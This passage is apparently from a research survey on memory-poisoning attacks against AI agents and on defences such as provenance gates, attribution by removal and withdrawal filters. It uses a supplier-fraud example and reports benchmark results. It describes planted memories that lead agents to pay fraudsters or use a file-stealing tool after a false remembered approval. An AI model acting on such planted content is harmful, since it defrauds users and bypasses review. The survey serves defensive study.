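An independent checker would therefore need the original PDF and an origin label set by the software. Code could verify the quote and the role of the message it came from, and a different model could judge whether the passage supports the claim. That model should see the entry and its source but not the extraction model's reasons for storing the entry, which might persuade it. The judge in Li and colleagues' audit similarly saw only the claim and the cited source with its timestamps. Limiting the checker's output to a score would stop hostile text from making it take other actions, though the text could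 still influence the score.

To check whether the claim is true, the checker would need evidence that the PDF's author could not have supplied, such as bank details the company verified before the PDF arrived, or a call to the supplier on a number already on file. Calling a number printed in the PDF would only give the fraudster a chance to confirm the false account.

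## What should a memory of doubtful origin be allowed to do?

Suppose nobody calls the supplier, and the entry about the new account goes into the store. The assistant can use it to tell the worker what the PDF contained with little harm, but using it to pay an invoice is much riskier. A system can therefore keep a doubtful memory but limit its authority, meaning the kinds of action it can justify. This requires checking where the entry came from and what the agent is about to do with it, but not whether the entry is true.

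### The least trusted source sets the limit

The rule behind this approach comes from information-flow control, a field of computer security that labels data by trustworthiness and tracks the labels as programs combine the data. Louck traces the rule to K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which low-integrity input can't raise the trust of anything derived from it. An agent that follows the rule gives a derived memory no more authority than its least trusted source. A summary of the supplier's PDF stays as untrusted as the PDF, however often a model rewrites it. MemLineage's trust formula follows the same idea but leaves out sources whose estimated influence falls below a threshold.

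Two systems from 2025 brought information-flow control to language-model agents. One is Fides, by Costa and colleagues, a tracking tool mentioned earlier. The other, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads, so text in a document can't change the plan. Louck points out that both work within a single session, so neither covers memories the agent uses in later sessions.

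### A firewall between memory and tools

Xu and colleagues carry the labels across sessions with the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). When the agent writes a memory, the software stores the text with its source, trust level, history of rewrites, risk labels and a flag for outside content. The model supplies only the text. The six trust levels are, from lowest to highest, unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The rule for a claim q in a memory m is

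auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here supp(q) is the set of original inputs that support the claim, and min picks the lowest level among them. The rule applies to each claim separately, so the merged entry 212 would have two levels: user history for the payment date and external for the account. Only an event that the software records, such as the worker clicking a button to confirm the account, can raise a level. The event must match the user, target, class of action and scope.

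Before each tool call, a gate identifies the memories behind it and compares their trust with the risk of the action:

1. If the call cites memory IDs, the gate uses those memories.
2. If not, it compares the accounts, addresses and file names in the call with the stored metadata.
3. If several memories match, it keeps all of them. If the match is unclear or missing, it counts every retrieved memory as support.
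4. It takes the lowest trust level among these memories and checks it against the level that the action requires.

| Class of action | Examples | Lowest level that can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, inspecting a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending an email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Paying, booking | User-confirmed |
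| Credentials | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

No language model is used in the decision, so the wording of a memory can't influence it. The next table applies the policy to the supplier case.

| Situation | Level of the account claim | Level required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker asks which account the PDF gives | External | External | The agent answers |
| The worker types "pay the March invoice" | External | User-confirmed | The gate stops the payment or asks for confirmation |
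| Same request, and the worker once confirmed the old account | External, because that confirmation has a different target | User-confirmed | The gate stops the payment or asks for confirmation |
| Same request, and the worker has confirmed the new account | User-confirmed | User-confirmed | The agent pays the fraudster |

The gate still counts this entry even though it lacks an account number, because the gate counts every retrieved memory when there is no clear match. Even if the worker had mentioned the correct account in January, the agent would still need a confirmation, because user history ranks below the level required for payments.

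In the last row, the firewall works as intended, but the money is still lost. Xu and colleagues exclude cases where someone tricks the user into giving a genuine confirmation.

### How well did the firewall work?

Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on the laundering attacks described earlier and on several new sets. When labels were correct, PPMF blocked every unauthorised action, and in the main comparison it allowed every action with a recorded confirmation. In one set, the agent could actually post reviews, send emails and delete files on a web server. PPMF stopped all 20 attacks in that set, which had all succeeded without a defence. Another set used 3,680 web pages from BrowseSafe-Bench, a benchmark for browser agents. A keyword filter on the pages' HTML let 68.9% of those attacks through.

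The perfect scores result largely from how the researchers built the tests. In the BrowseSafe-Bench set, for example, they paired every malicious page with an unconfirmed action and every harmless page with a confirmed one, so the gate only had to check whether a confirmation existed. The tests therefore show that the software enforces its rule, but they provide little evidence about messier cases, such as a confirmation that covers only part of an action.

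On AgentDojo, with memories written by Qwen2.5 14B, the undefended agent completed only 4% of the legitimate actions, even though nothing blocked them. The agent with PPMF completed all of them, presumably because PPMF's records kept details that the ordinary summaries had lost. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

In tests that removed parts of the system, a filter meant to recover the source from finished summaries stopped no attacks, because the summaries no longer contained it. A gate without stored provenance stopped all attacks, but on most test sets it also blocked every legitimate action. A version that had no gate and only filtered memories by their stored provenance did as well as the full system in this comparison. So the results support storing the origin outside the text more clearly than they support the gate's finer distinctions.

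Retrieval can also cause false blocks. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories and retrieved ten, only 79.4% of legitimate actions went ahead, because the search often missed the memory with the confirmation. Retrieving 20 memories instead of ten raised this to 99.0%.

They then corrupted the labels:

| Fault in the labels | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
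| 20% of provenance missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels set too low | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing labels only make the system less convenient, because the software treats unlabeled memories as untrusted. Wrong labels are more dangerous, since attacks succeeded at a rate close to the share of corrupted labels. No legitimate actions were lost in the last two rows either, so a company that watched only for blocked work wouldn't notice the problem.

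### Louck's alternative: two independent confirmations

PPMF asks the user to approve risky actions. Louck's design, TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"), also accepts confirmation from other systems. "Non-malleable" means that rewriting a memory cannot raise its authority. The design has four parts.

When the software writes a memory, it assigns a fixed label based on the channel the memory arrived through. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions, the agent's own notes can inform answers, and outside content cannot justify anything.

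Anything derived from outside content, including the agent's summaries of it, keeps the lowest trust label. So does a tool's output if the agent passed untrusted content into the call.

If an account number comes from an untrusted memory, the agent may use it for a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user authorises the payment. Independent sources have separate identities and administrators and don't take their data from the same place. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two copies of a web page could not. The user's authorisation is valid once and names the tool, account and amount, so an attacker can't swap the account after the user has approved it.

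**A decision log.** The software adds every write, promotion and decision to a hash chain.

In the supplier case, the register would still hold the old account and the bank would not match the new one to the supplier, so the software would ask the worker to authorise the exact payment. If the change were genuine and both sources already had it, the software could make the payment without asking the worker.

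### What do the theorems prove?

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a simplified memory system. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, tested the theorems on a version with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. The security condition is that a memory of untrusted origin must not lead to a risky action without enough independent confirmations or a fresh authorisation from the user.

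According to the first theorem, a gate fails if it relies on a memory's content or on a link that rewriting can break. The checker found a short route to failure in which the agent stores outside text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. The second theorem is that the condition also fails if the software doesn't fix origin labels when it writes a memory. The third is that fixed labels and the confirmation rule together are enough for the condition to hold. In that version, it held in all 3,270 reachable states.

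A real store has far more than three slots, so to extend the third theorem, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. The checker confirmed for the small model that no step breaks the condition, starting from every state that met it, including states the system would never reach. Louck then argued by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. A complete machine-checked proof for stores of any size doesn't exist yet.

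The third theorem is narrower than "machine-checked guarantee" may suggest. In the model, the gate tests the security condition itself before an action. The proof shows that writing, paraphrasing and promoting memories can't create a way around the gate. It assumes that the labels are correct, and it doesn't cover how to find out which memory a real agent used. Louck acknowledges that an agent could assemble an account number from several fragments in its context without the software detecting it.

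### The benchmark over eight models

Louck included TMA-NM in the same eight-model test that produced the laundering rates given earlier. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of the other defences. A "supported" action has two trusted confirmations. The last column shows how often the agent carried out an unsupported but legitimate action without asking, so a lower figure is safer.

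| Defence | Direct attacks succeeded | Laundered attacks succeeded | Supported actions allowed | Unsupported actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering route, so the true attack success rate on each is probably below 2%. The single-session row is meant to represent CaMeL and Fides, but Louck didn't run the original systems. Its rule does no better than having no defence because it treats memory as clean.

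The result held in more realistic settings. A multi-turn agent that looked up information before acting carried out the attack in 61.7% of 128 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. With Mem0 as the memory store, the rates were 50% and 0% of 96 runs. Mem0 rewrote the memories, but the labels survived because the software kept them in its own record. An attacker who knew the design and wrote fake confirmations into a document also failed, since text in a document doesn't count as a trusted source.

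Louck also removed one part of the defence at a time. Attacks succeeded as often without origin labels as with no defence. Without the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log affected neither attacks nor task completion, which makes sense because the log only helps with later audits.

Finally, Louck compromised the sources that confirm a value. No attacks succeeded with one compromised source. With two independent ones, 67% succeeded, but raising the threshold to three confirmations stopped them all. When the two compromised sources shared the same upstream data, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the software only counted confirmations, but none did if it checked that the sources were independent.

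### Where could both designs fail?

Both gates rely on correct origin labels. In the earlier example, the fraudster enters the new account number in an online form, and the accounting software copies it. Louck's rule tracks the data that an agent passes into a tool, not the data already in it, so if the accounting software counts as trusted, the fraudster's number does too. The published procedure requires two confirmations only when a retrieved untrusted memory points to the same number. If the search missed the PDF's entry, the agent could pay without asking anyone. This is an inference from the procedure, not a test result. Xu and colleagues give a tool's output the lowest trust level of its inputs, but their software would also need a record that the number came from a web form.

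Both designs also leave answers mostly unprotected. The gate may block the payment, but the assistant can still tell the worker that the supplier has a new account. If the worker then enters that account number on the bank's website, the payment bypasses the gate. In Louck's tests, biased answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM.

The designers of both systems ran the evaluations described so far. In *SAFE-Mem*, a rival group, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), tested Louck's TMA-NM software on MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark of Dash and colleagues. (This is not the group behind QEMem.) Under the stricter of two interpretations, the software withheld every memory derived from outside content. Only 0.5% to 2.7% of attacks then influenced an answer, but the agent could recall just 2.0% to 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember. Most of those requests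 had reached the agent alongside a document or web page, so the software treated them as untrusted too.

The other interpretation blocked only sensitive values, such as a payment's account number, and 39.4% of attacks succeeded. This interpretation is closer to Louck's aim, since TMA-NM allows untrusted memories to inform answers. The test scores answers, so it penalises TMA-NM for something Louck never claimed it would prevent. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own system. Their results still show a drawback that Louck's benchmark missed, because its legitimate tasks tested actions, not recall of what users had said.

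### One memory, several permitted uses

SAFE-Mem, the system that Li and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this loss by deciding separately for each use of a claim. It gives every claim three labels. The *kind* describes what the claim would commit the agent to, from weakest to strongest: description, attribute, preference, rule or permission. The *authority* is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish. A user's own message can establish a permission, but a document can establish only a description of what the document contains. The *scope* states whom the authority covers. The claim's effective level is the lower of kind and authority:

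λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

When a request arrives, a model decides which kind of claim the answer needs. The software retrieves only claims whose level is high enough. For any claim above a description, the scope must also include the person concerned. The supplier's claim would count as a description because it comes from a PDF. The agent could use it to answer "What did the PDF say about payments?" but would not receive it when the worker asked "Which account should I use for this supplier?"

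If a user asks the agent to remember something, the software extracts the claim from the user's own sentences, without access to any documents in the session. The claim then keeps the user's authority even if one of those documents was a suspicious PDF.

The next table shows the range across four language models on MPBench, in percent. The last column gives accuracy on LoCoMo without attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that influenced an answer | Requested memories recalled | Correct answers on LoCoMo |
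|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8 | 71.5–79.5 | 39.5–50.4 |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4 | 67.9–81.1 | 39.5–50.1 |
| TMA-NM, strict | 0.5–2.7 | 2.0–9.6 | 39.5–50.4 |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2 | 83.1–86.3 | 47.0–61.3 |

SAFE-Mem lets false claims into the store but restricts their use. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent stored the attacker's claim in 57.6% of cases, but the claim reached the model's context for the later request in only 2.8%. Part of SAFE-Mem's gain on LoCoMo comes from its memory graph, which also returns the speakers' original words. The restrictions themselves lower the LoCoMo score by a few points.

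The scope label matters when several people share one memory. Li and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital assistant. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but the software blocked all of it from running. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

The judgment of what a request needs is SAFE-Mem's weakest part, because a model makes it. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on whether a request needed more than a description in 94.0% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 85.3%. If the model mistakes a request for a decision for a request for a description, SAFE-Mem admits the attacker's claim. But an attacker can't rewrite the user's request, and attacks rewritten to exploit SAFE-Mem's other parts succeeded at most 1.4 percentage points more often.

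In the supplier case, SAFE-Mem would look for memories that contain the account number before the tool call and refuse the call if all of them ranked too low. But if the agent copied the number from the reopened PDF instead, the check as described would find no matching memory and allow the payment. PPMF handles this better because it treats a missing match as a reason to distrust everything retrieved.

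### How much weight does a remembered approval carry?

SAFE-Mem hides low-ranking claims from the model. When Li and colleagues instead showed these claims with a label limiting their use to description, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, measured how far a memory can override a warning. The test agent had a tool that supposedly reported the computer's status but actually stole files. A user then asked the agent for a routine status check. In some runs, the tool's description included a warning to the agent to inspect the tool's code first and not to use the tool if it couldn't. In others, the agent's memory contained a false statement that the user had approved the tool and that no further review was needed. Han ran each combination 180 times across three agent programs and three models.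 The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent used the malicious tool.

| Condition | All models | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 9.4 | 10.0 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Warning and false approval in memory | 61.7 | 16.7 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| Same, with a note that past records are unverified and authorise nothing | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

The agents used the tool in 90.6% of runs with neither a warning nor a memory, and in every run with the false approval alone. DeepSeek always followed the warning when no memory contradicted it, but ignored it in nine out of ten runs when the memory did. GLM still mostly followed the warning in that case. A developer who tested a warning on one model would therefore learn little about how it works on another.

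The strength of the wording also mattered. In a smaller test with the warning in place, the models used the tool in 22.5% of runs when the memory contained a weak statement, 35.0% when it contained a record of approval, 45.0% when it contained an instruction to skip the review, and 85.0% when it contained the full false approval. The rise was steady on DeepSeek but not on MiniMax. This adds to Kwon's finding that models respond to how certain a memory sounds, since the memory here claimed permission and not just a fact.

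The note that downgrades past records worked surprisingly well for a single statement. But Han didn't test how it affects genuine approvals, and an agent that ignored all of them would keep asking the same questions. The warning also reduced use of the tool when it was harmless, from 92.8% of runs to 51.7%, though agents usually completed the task another way. Han recommends such text as a risk signal alongside permissions and sandboxes, not as a replacement for them.

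### What do defences cost when nobody attacks?

Most memories are harmless, so a defence's drawbacks affect users far more often than its benefits do. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these drawbacks for four simple defences on five LoCoMo conversations without any attacks. Each run had 750 turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik repeated every condition three times.

| Defence | What it does | Extra tokens | What it removed |
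|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks turns with known injection phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that don't come from the user | 0% | Nothing |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each turn before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Retrieval filter | A model judges each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories judged |

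None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the test could easily miss a loss of one or two percentage points. The provenance check didn't change accuracy, but it had nothing to act on because the dataset doesn't record where turns come from and the software treated them all as the user's. This result therefore doesn't show how real provenance checks affect accuracy. Anomaly detection appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts afterwards.

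The retrieval filter did more damage than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 removals, the memory's content justified only two, and 26 removed a memory relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The filter received each memory without the question or the original message, so it had little information on which to base a decision.

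An earlier version of the study reported that this filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the runs with the filter had used a different model from the runs without it. The change of model explained 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the rest could have been chance. Other comparisons of defences could contain the same mistake if they don't keep the model fixed.

Bhowmik tested no gate that acts just before a tool call, so these figures don't cover PPMF or TMA-NM. Such gates add little computing time, about 0.15 milliseconds per case for PPMF in one test and just over a microsecond per decision for TMA-NM. The larger burden is on the worker's attention. Xu and colleagues didn't measure long-term confirmation fatigue, and Louck leaves open how often two independent sources would be available to spare the user a question. If the worker approves payments as readily as testers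 approved dangerous commands in Claude Code, the worker will probably confirm the fraudster's account.

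## How are bad memories found and removed afterwards?

Suppose the worker confirms the fraudster's account and the assistant pays the March invoice into it. Two weeks later, the real supplier asks where its money is. An investigator has to find the memories that led to the payment, trace anything that came from them, withdraw the false entries, and test whether the assistant would still make the same mistake.

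### Why the harm comes to light late

On 3 March the assistant summarised a PDF and saved a short note, and no alarm went off because nothing visibly harmful happened that day. In an article republished by the South African site Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study of such delayed harm, done with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers (which cause harm only after a cue) and slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article gives no detection rates, so we can't tell from it how often these checks miss them.

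Checking each step separately is unlikely to catch the supplier attack. No money moves when the agent writes the memory entry, and when the agent later pays, it follows what looks like an established habit. A reviewer has to look at both sessions together to connect the payment with the PDF.

To make that connection, the investigator needs a record of the memories the agent read before it paid. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a log of tool calls contains this information only if the agent retrieves memories through a tool or the surrounding software logs its own retrievals. OpenClaw's memory searches would therefore appear in the log. HERMES loads its memory without a tool call, so the log would not include that step unless the software recorded it.

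An investigator without this record can repeat the search, but the store may have changed since the payment. They may also blame the model, but replacing it would leave the false entry in the store for the next model.

### Removing one memory at a time

The log may show that ten memories were in the context when the assistant paid, but reading them may not reveal which one caused the payment. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight with five memories in its context. The agent leaks the user's credentials to an attacker's payment address, which it got from a memory that looks routine. Another of the five looks suspicious but is harmless.

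Attribution by removal tests the effect of each memory directly. The investigator replays the task in a copy of the system with a simulated bank, leaves out one memory, and checks whether the assistant still pays the fraudster. The influence of a memory m is

influence(m) = harm with all memories − harm without m,

where harm is 1 if the money goes to the fraudster and 0 if it doesn't. If the payment goes wrong with all ten memories but not without entry 207, the influence of entry 207 is 1 − 0 = 1. Ten memories take ten replays. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because each memory can be either in or out.

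The method that needs less computation can miss memories that are harmful only together. Suppose the fraudster's PDF, email and website each left an entry containing the new account, and the assistant trusts the account only if at least two entries agree.

| Planted entries left in the store | Where the payment goes |
|---|---|
| All three | Fraudster |
| PDF and email | Fraudster |
| PDF and website | Fraudster |
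| Email and website | Fraudster |
| Any one of them | Supplier |

No single entry could cause the payment, but any two could together. Removing one therefore doesn't prevent the payment, so each entry has an influence of 0 and all three appear harmless. Removing memories in pairs would reveal them, but would require 45 more replays for ten memories. It would also fail if there were four planted entries.

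A true memory can also get a high score. For example, the store might contain a genuine instruction to pay small invoices without asking. If removing that instruction would make the assistant ask the worker about the March invoice instead of paying it, the instruction gets an influence of 1. The investigator therefore still has to compare high-scoring entries with their sources before deleting them.

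Chance complicates the test further, because a model doesn't always act the same way. If the assistant pays the fraudster in only 60% of replays with all its memories, a harmless entry will seem responsible 40% of the time when it is removed and the task is replayed once. A majority vote over three replays lowers this only to 35%. A careful investigator would compare how often the assistant pays with and without each entry over many replays. For ten memories, twenty replays with each one removed and twenty with nothing removed add up to 220 replays.

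### MemAudit: replays and contradictions

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine attribution by removal with a second signal that needs no replays. They link similar entries in a graph and use a small language model to detect contradictions between them. An entry that contradicts its close neighbours gets a high anomaly score. After putting both signals on the same scale, MemAudit computes

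score(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m).

The method adds up each memory's influence across all the harmful events the investigator has collected and ranks the memories by this total. It then removes the highest-ranked ones together, because deleting them one by one could change the scores of those that remain.

In the supplier case, the entry with the new account and the older entry with the real account would contradict each other, so their anomaly scores would be similar. The replays would have to show which of the two led to the payment.

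Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on two versions of MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants records through queries. In one, the planted records made the agent give the wrong letter in multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when the user wanted a toothbrush. The planted records made up 20% of the store in the first test and 15% in the second. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after removal. Each method removed the same number of entries.

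| Task and model | Before | Random removal | Influence only | Anomaly only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

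Either signal alone let many attacks succeed, but combining them stopped nearly all. This result depends heavily on the weight of 0.6, since 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded with weights of 0.4 or 0.8. Tan and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the weight, so they may have picked the value that happened to suit these tests.

The method also stops working quite abruptly as the share of poisoned records grows. When it reached 25% in the question test, 40% to 70% of attacks succeeded after the audit. At 24% in the shopping test, 80% to 87% did, so the audit had achieved nothing. Tan and colleagues attribute this to planted records that support each other, as in the example with the PDF, email and website. Such records also stop looking like anomalies, because they agree with their neighbours. (The paper gives two results for DeepSeek at 20%, 10% in the main comparison and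 0% in the one that varies the share.)

The replays need a precise definition of harm. In these tests, the software checked whether the agent gave the attacker's answer letters or bought the attacker's product. The supplier's investigator could similarly check for the fraudster's account number, but a memory that subtly biases the assistant's advice would be much harder to score.

Tan and colleagues don't report how many legitimate memories an audit removes or how the agent did on unrelated tasks. In the question test, an attack success rate of zero means that the agent answered the attacked questions correctly, so at least the memories needed for those answers survived.

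### DriftGuard: predicting the result of a replay

An investigator can wait for replays to finish, but a working agent can't run one for every retrieved memory before every action. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and use the results to train a detector:

1. At each action in a training task, a language model rewrites one retrieved memory to take out any suspected harmful content.
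2. The agent continues from the same point twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
3. The software records whether the rewriting changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation, or rescued a task that had failed.
4. It repeats this three times for each memory and takes the majority result.
5. A model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict these four outcomes from what the agent knows before it acts.

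During operation, this model predicts the four probabilities for each retrieved memory, and the highest is used as the memory's risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

Pan and colleagues report the share of harmful memories that DriftGuard caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The table applies their rates for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna to 1,000 retrieved memories.

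| Benchmark | Harmful memories | Caught | Harmless memories flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 64 | 43 | 94 | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 106 | 77 | 89 | 46% |
| MPBench | 41 | 23 | 96 | 19% |

DriftGuard did better than general-purpose models that received the same information without this training. It caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful memories on the three benchmarks, while the best of those models, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40%. Most of DriftGuard's flags would still be wrong on all three benchmarks. In operation, DriftGuard uses a threshold tuned to each dataset, so its false alarm rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

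A false alarm does less harm in DriftGuard than in MemAudit because DriftGuard rewrites a memory instead of deleting it, although the rewriting can still lose a detail. The published procedure changes only the copy that the agent is about to read, so someone still has to remove the original from the store.

The detector relies on what the agent has done so far in the task. Pan and colleagues tested this using the share of flags that were correct, averaged over all thresholds. On AgentPoison, this score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 without the history, and to 0.39 with the history in the wrong order. This makes sense because the same memory can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. The supplier entry, for example, does little damage while the assistant is summarising documents.

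DriftGuard's training replays change one memory at a time, so it probably also misses memories that are harmful only in combination. Pan and colleagues don't report results for such cases separately.

### Tracing what came from the false entry

Once the investigator suspects entry 207, they need to find everything derived from it. A lineage graph like MemLineage's would lead them to the merged entry 212. It might not include other effects, such as a saved payment procedure or a message to another agent.

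A broader graph appears in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. (This group is not the one behind SAFE-Mem or QEMem.) Their Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials", connects an agent's lasting parts, such as models, tools and stored memories, with the events of each run, such as inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Labels on the graph record where something came from, what it had permission to do and whether the user confirmed it. An audit then has four stages:

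| Stage | In the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Find a suspicious event | The payment to the new account |
| Trace backwards | From the payment to entry 207, the assistant's summary and PDF 41 |
| Trace forwards | From entry 207 to entry 212, the record of the payment and any saved procedure |
| Judge the path | Did an outside document lead to a payment without the necessary approval? |

The last stage could go wrong here because the worker did approve the payment, so a rule that checks only for missing approvals would pass it. The investigator would need a rule that also checks what evidence the worker saw before approving.

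Li and colleagues built an OpenClaw plug-in that creates these graphs and tested it on four staged attacks, one of which involved memory poisoning across sessions. They reconstructed the chain of events in each case. These cases show that the graph can hold the evidence an investigator needs, but they don't measure how often it misses a connection or adds a wrong one. The reasoning nodes are also weak evidence because they rely on the model's own account of its reasoning.

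### Why deleting the first entry may not be enough

Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft built *MemoryDojo* to follow a false memory through a long series of tasks. It has 155 series of 3 to 60 sessions, assembled from AgentDojo's four types of task. In the main tests, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first session. The agent then does ordinary tasks, and the memory system saves new entries after each session.

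The benchmark distinguishes two ways the attacker's content can reach a later session. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed during the attack session. In propagation, it retrieves an entry that received the content after the attack session. This can happen when the agent follows the false memory and the system then stores a record of its actions.

The table covers 93 series, each limited to one type of task. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the attacker had optimised the text for each memory system. The three middle columns split the sessions in which the agent retrieved any of the attacker's content. All figures are percentages.

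| Memory system | Later tasks with poisoned retrieval | First entries only | New entries only | Both | Later tasks that served the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4 | 37.2 | 13.3 | 49.6 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 62.7 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 53.9 | 4.3 | 41.7 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 92.8 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |

The share of poisoned retrievals that included at least one descendant (the "new entries only" and "both" columns added together) ranges from 37% for Graphiti to 63% for A-MEM. Deleting only the first entries at the end of these runs would have left those descendants in the store. When the attacker had not optimised the text, the share was 18% to 40%.

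The benchmark's developers leave defences to future work and did not test the effect of deleting entries. The figures therefore show that copies exist, but not how much harm they would do after the original was deleted. The developers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. In the supplier case, the stored record of the March payment would have this effect, and it would look more convincing than entry 207 because the payment really took place.

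Bad memories may spread more in some real systems than in MemoryDojo, which leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system after a session. This means the memory system can't simply copy old entries into new ones. A system that saves the whole context would lack this protection.

Time and competition from other memories weakened the attack but did not end it. In the tests that mixed all four types of task, the share of later tasks that served the attacker fell with distance from the attack for four of the five systems. It stayed near 15% for Letta, which keeps a core memory in the context of every session. In another test, where the store started with memories from about 48 harmless conversations, the share fell to between 0% for Letta and 5.3% for Memora. But at least one later task still served the attacker in 45% of Memora's runs.

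### Do withdrawn entries stay withdrawn?

The investigator can delete the false entries or mark them as withdrawn. Marking preserves the evidence and lets the investigator reverse a mistake, but it works only if the memory system stops giving the marked entries to the agent.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems by storing an outdated policy together with its replacement, asking an ordinary question, and letting a model choose a safe or an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed a software release after a single review and the new one didn't. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

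The researchers stored the policies in two ways. In one, they marked the old policy as withdrawn. In the other, they supplied plain text about the change, and the system had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

| System | Old policy marked by the researchers | Change described only in text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it, ranked above the new policy | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
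| Mem0 | Withheld it by default, but returned it with the expiry filter off | Marked it in none |
| LangMem | Kept no old version | Marked it in none |
| cognee | Kept no old version | Marked it in none |
| Zep | Offers no way to store a marked policy | Marked it in 6 of 9, but doesn't show applications the mark |

When Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy, the agent took the unsafe action in 44.2% of 810 trials. With Mem0's filter off, the rate was 42.1%. A filter that excluded marked entries at retrieval reduced both rates to zero. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts hardly helped, because the text it received didn't indicate which policy was outdated. The overall rate with that instruction was 37.2%.

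Shen and colleagues state in their abstract that no system enforces withdrawal by default. That is too strong for the first column, since Mem0 enforced it and two other systems kept no old version, but it fits the second column better. Because of this difference, an investigator can't rely on adding a correction such as "the new account was fraudulent". They should mark or delete the false entry directly, then query the store to confirm that it no longer returns the entry.

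Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks entries as they pass from the store to the agent. It withholds any entry marked as withdrawn, and where two entries conflict, it withholds the older one. When changes were described only in text, the guard stopped all unsafe actions on Mem0, but on Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. Across all systems in that condition, it also withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still current. An earlier version estimated an entry's age from its position in the search results. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

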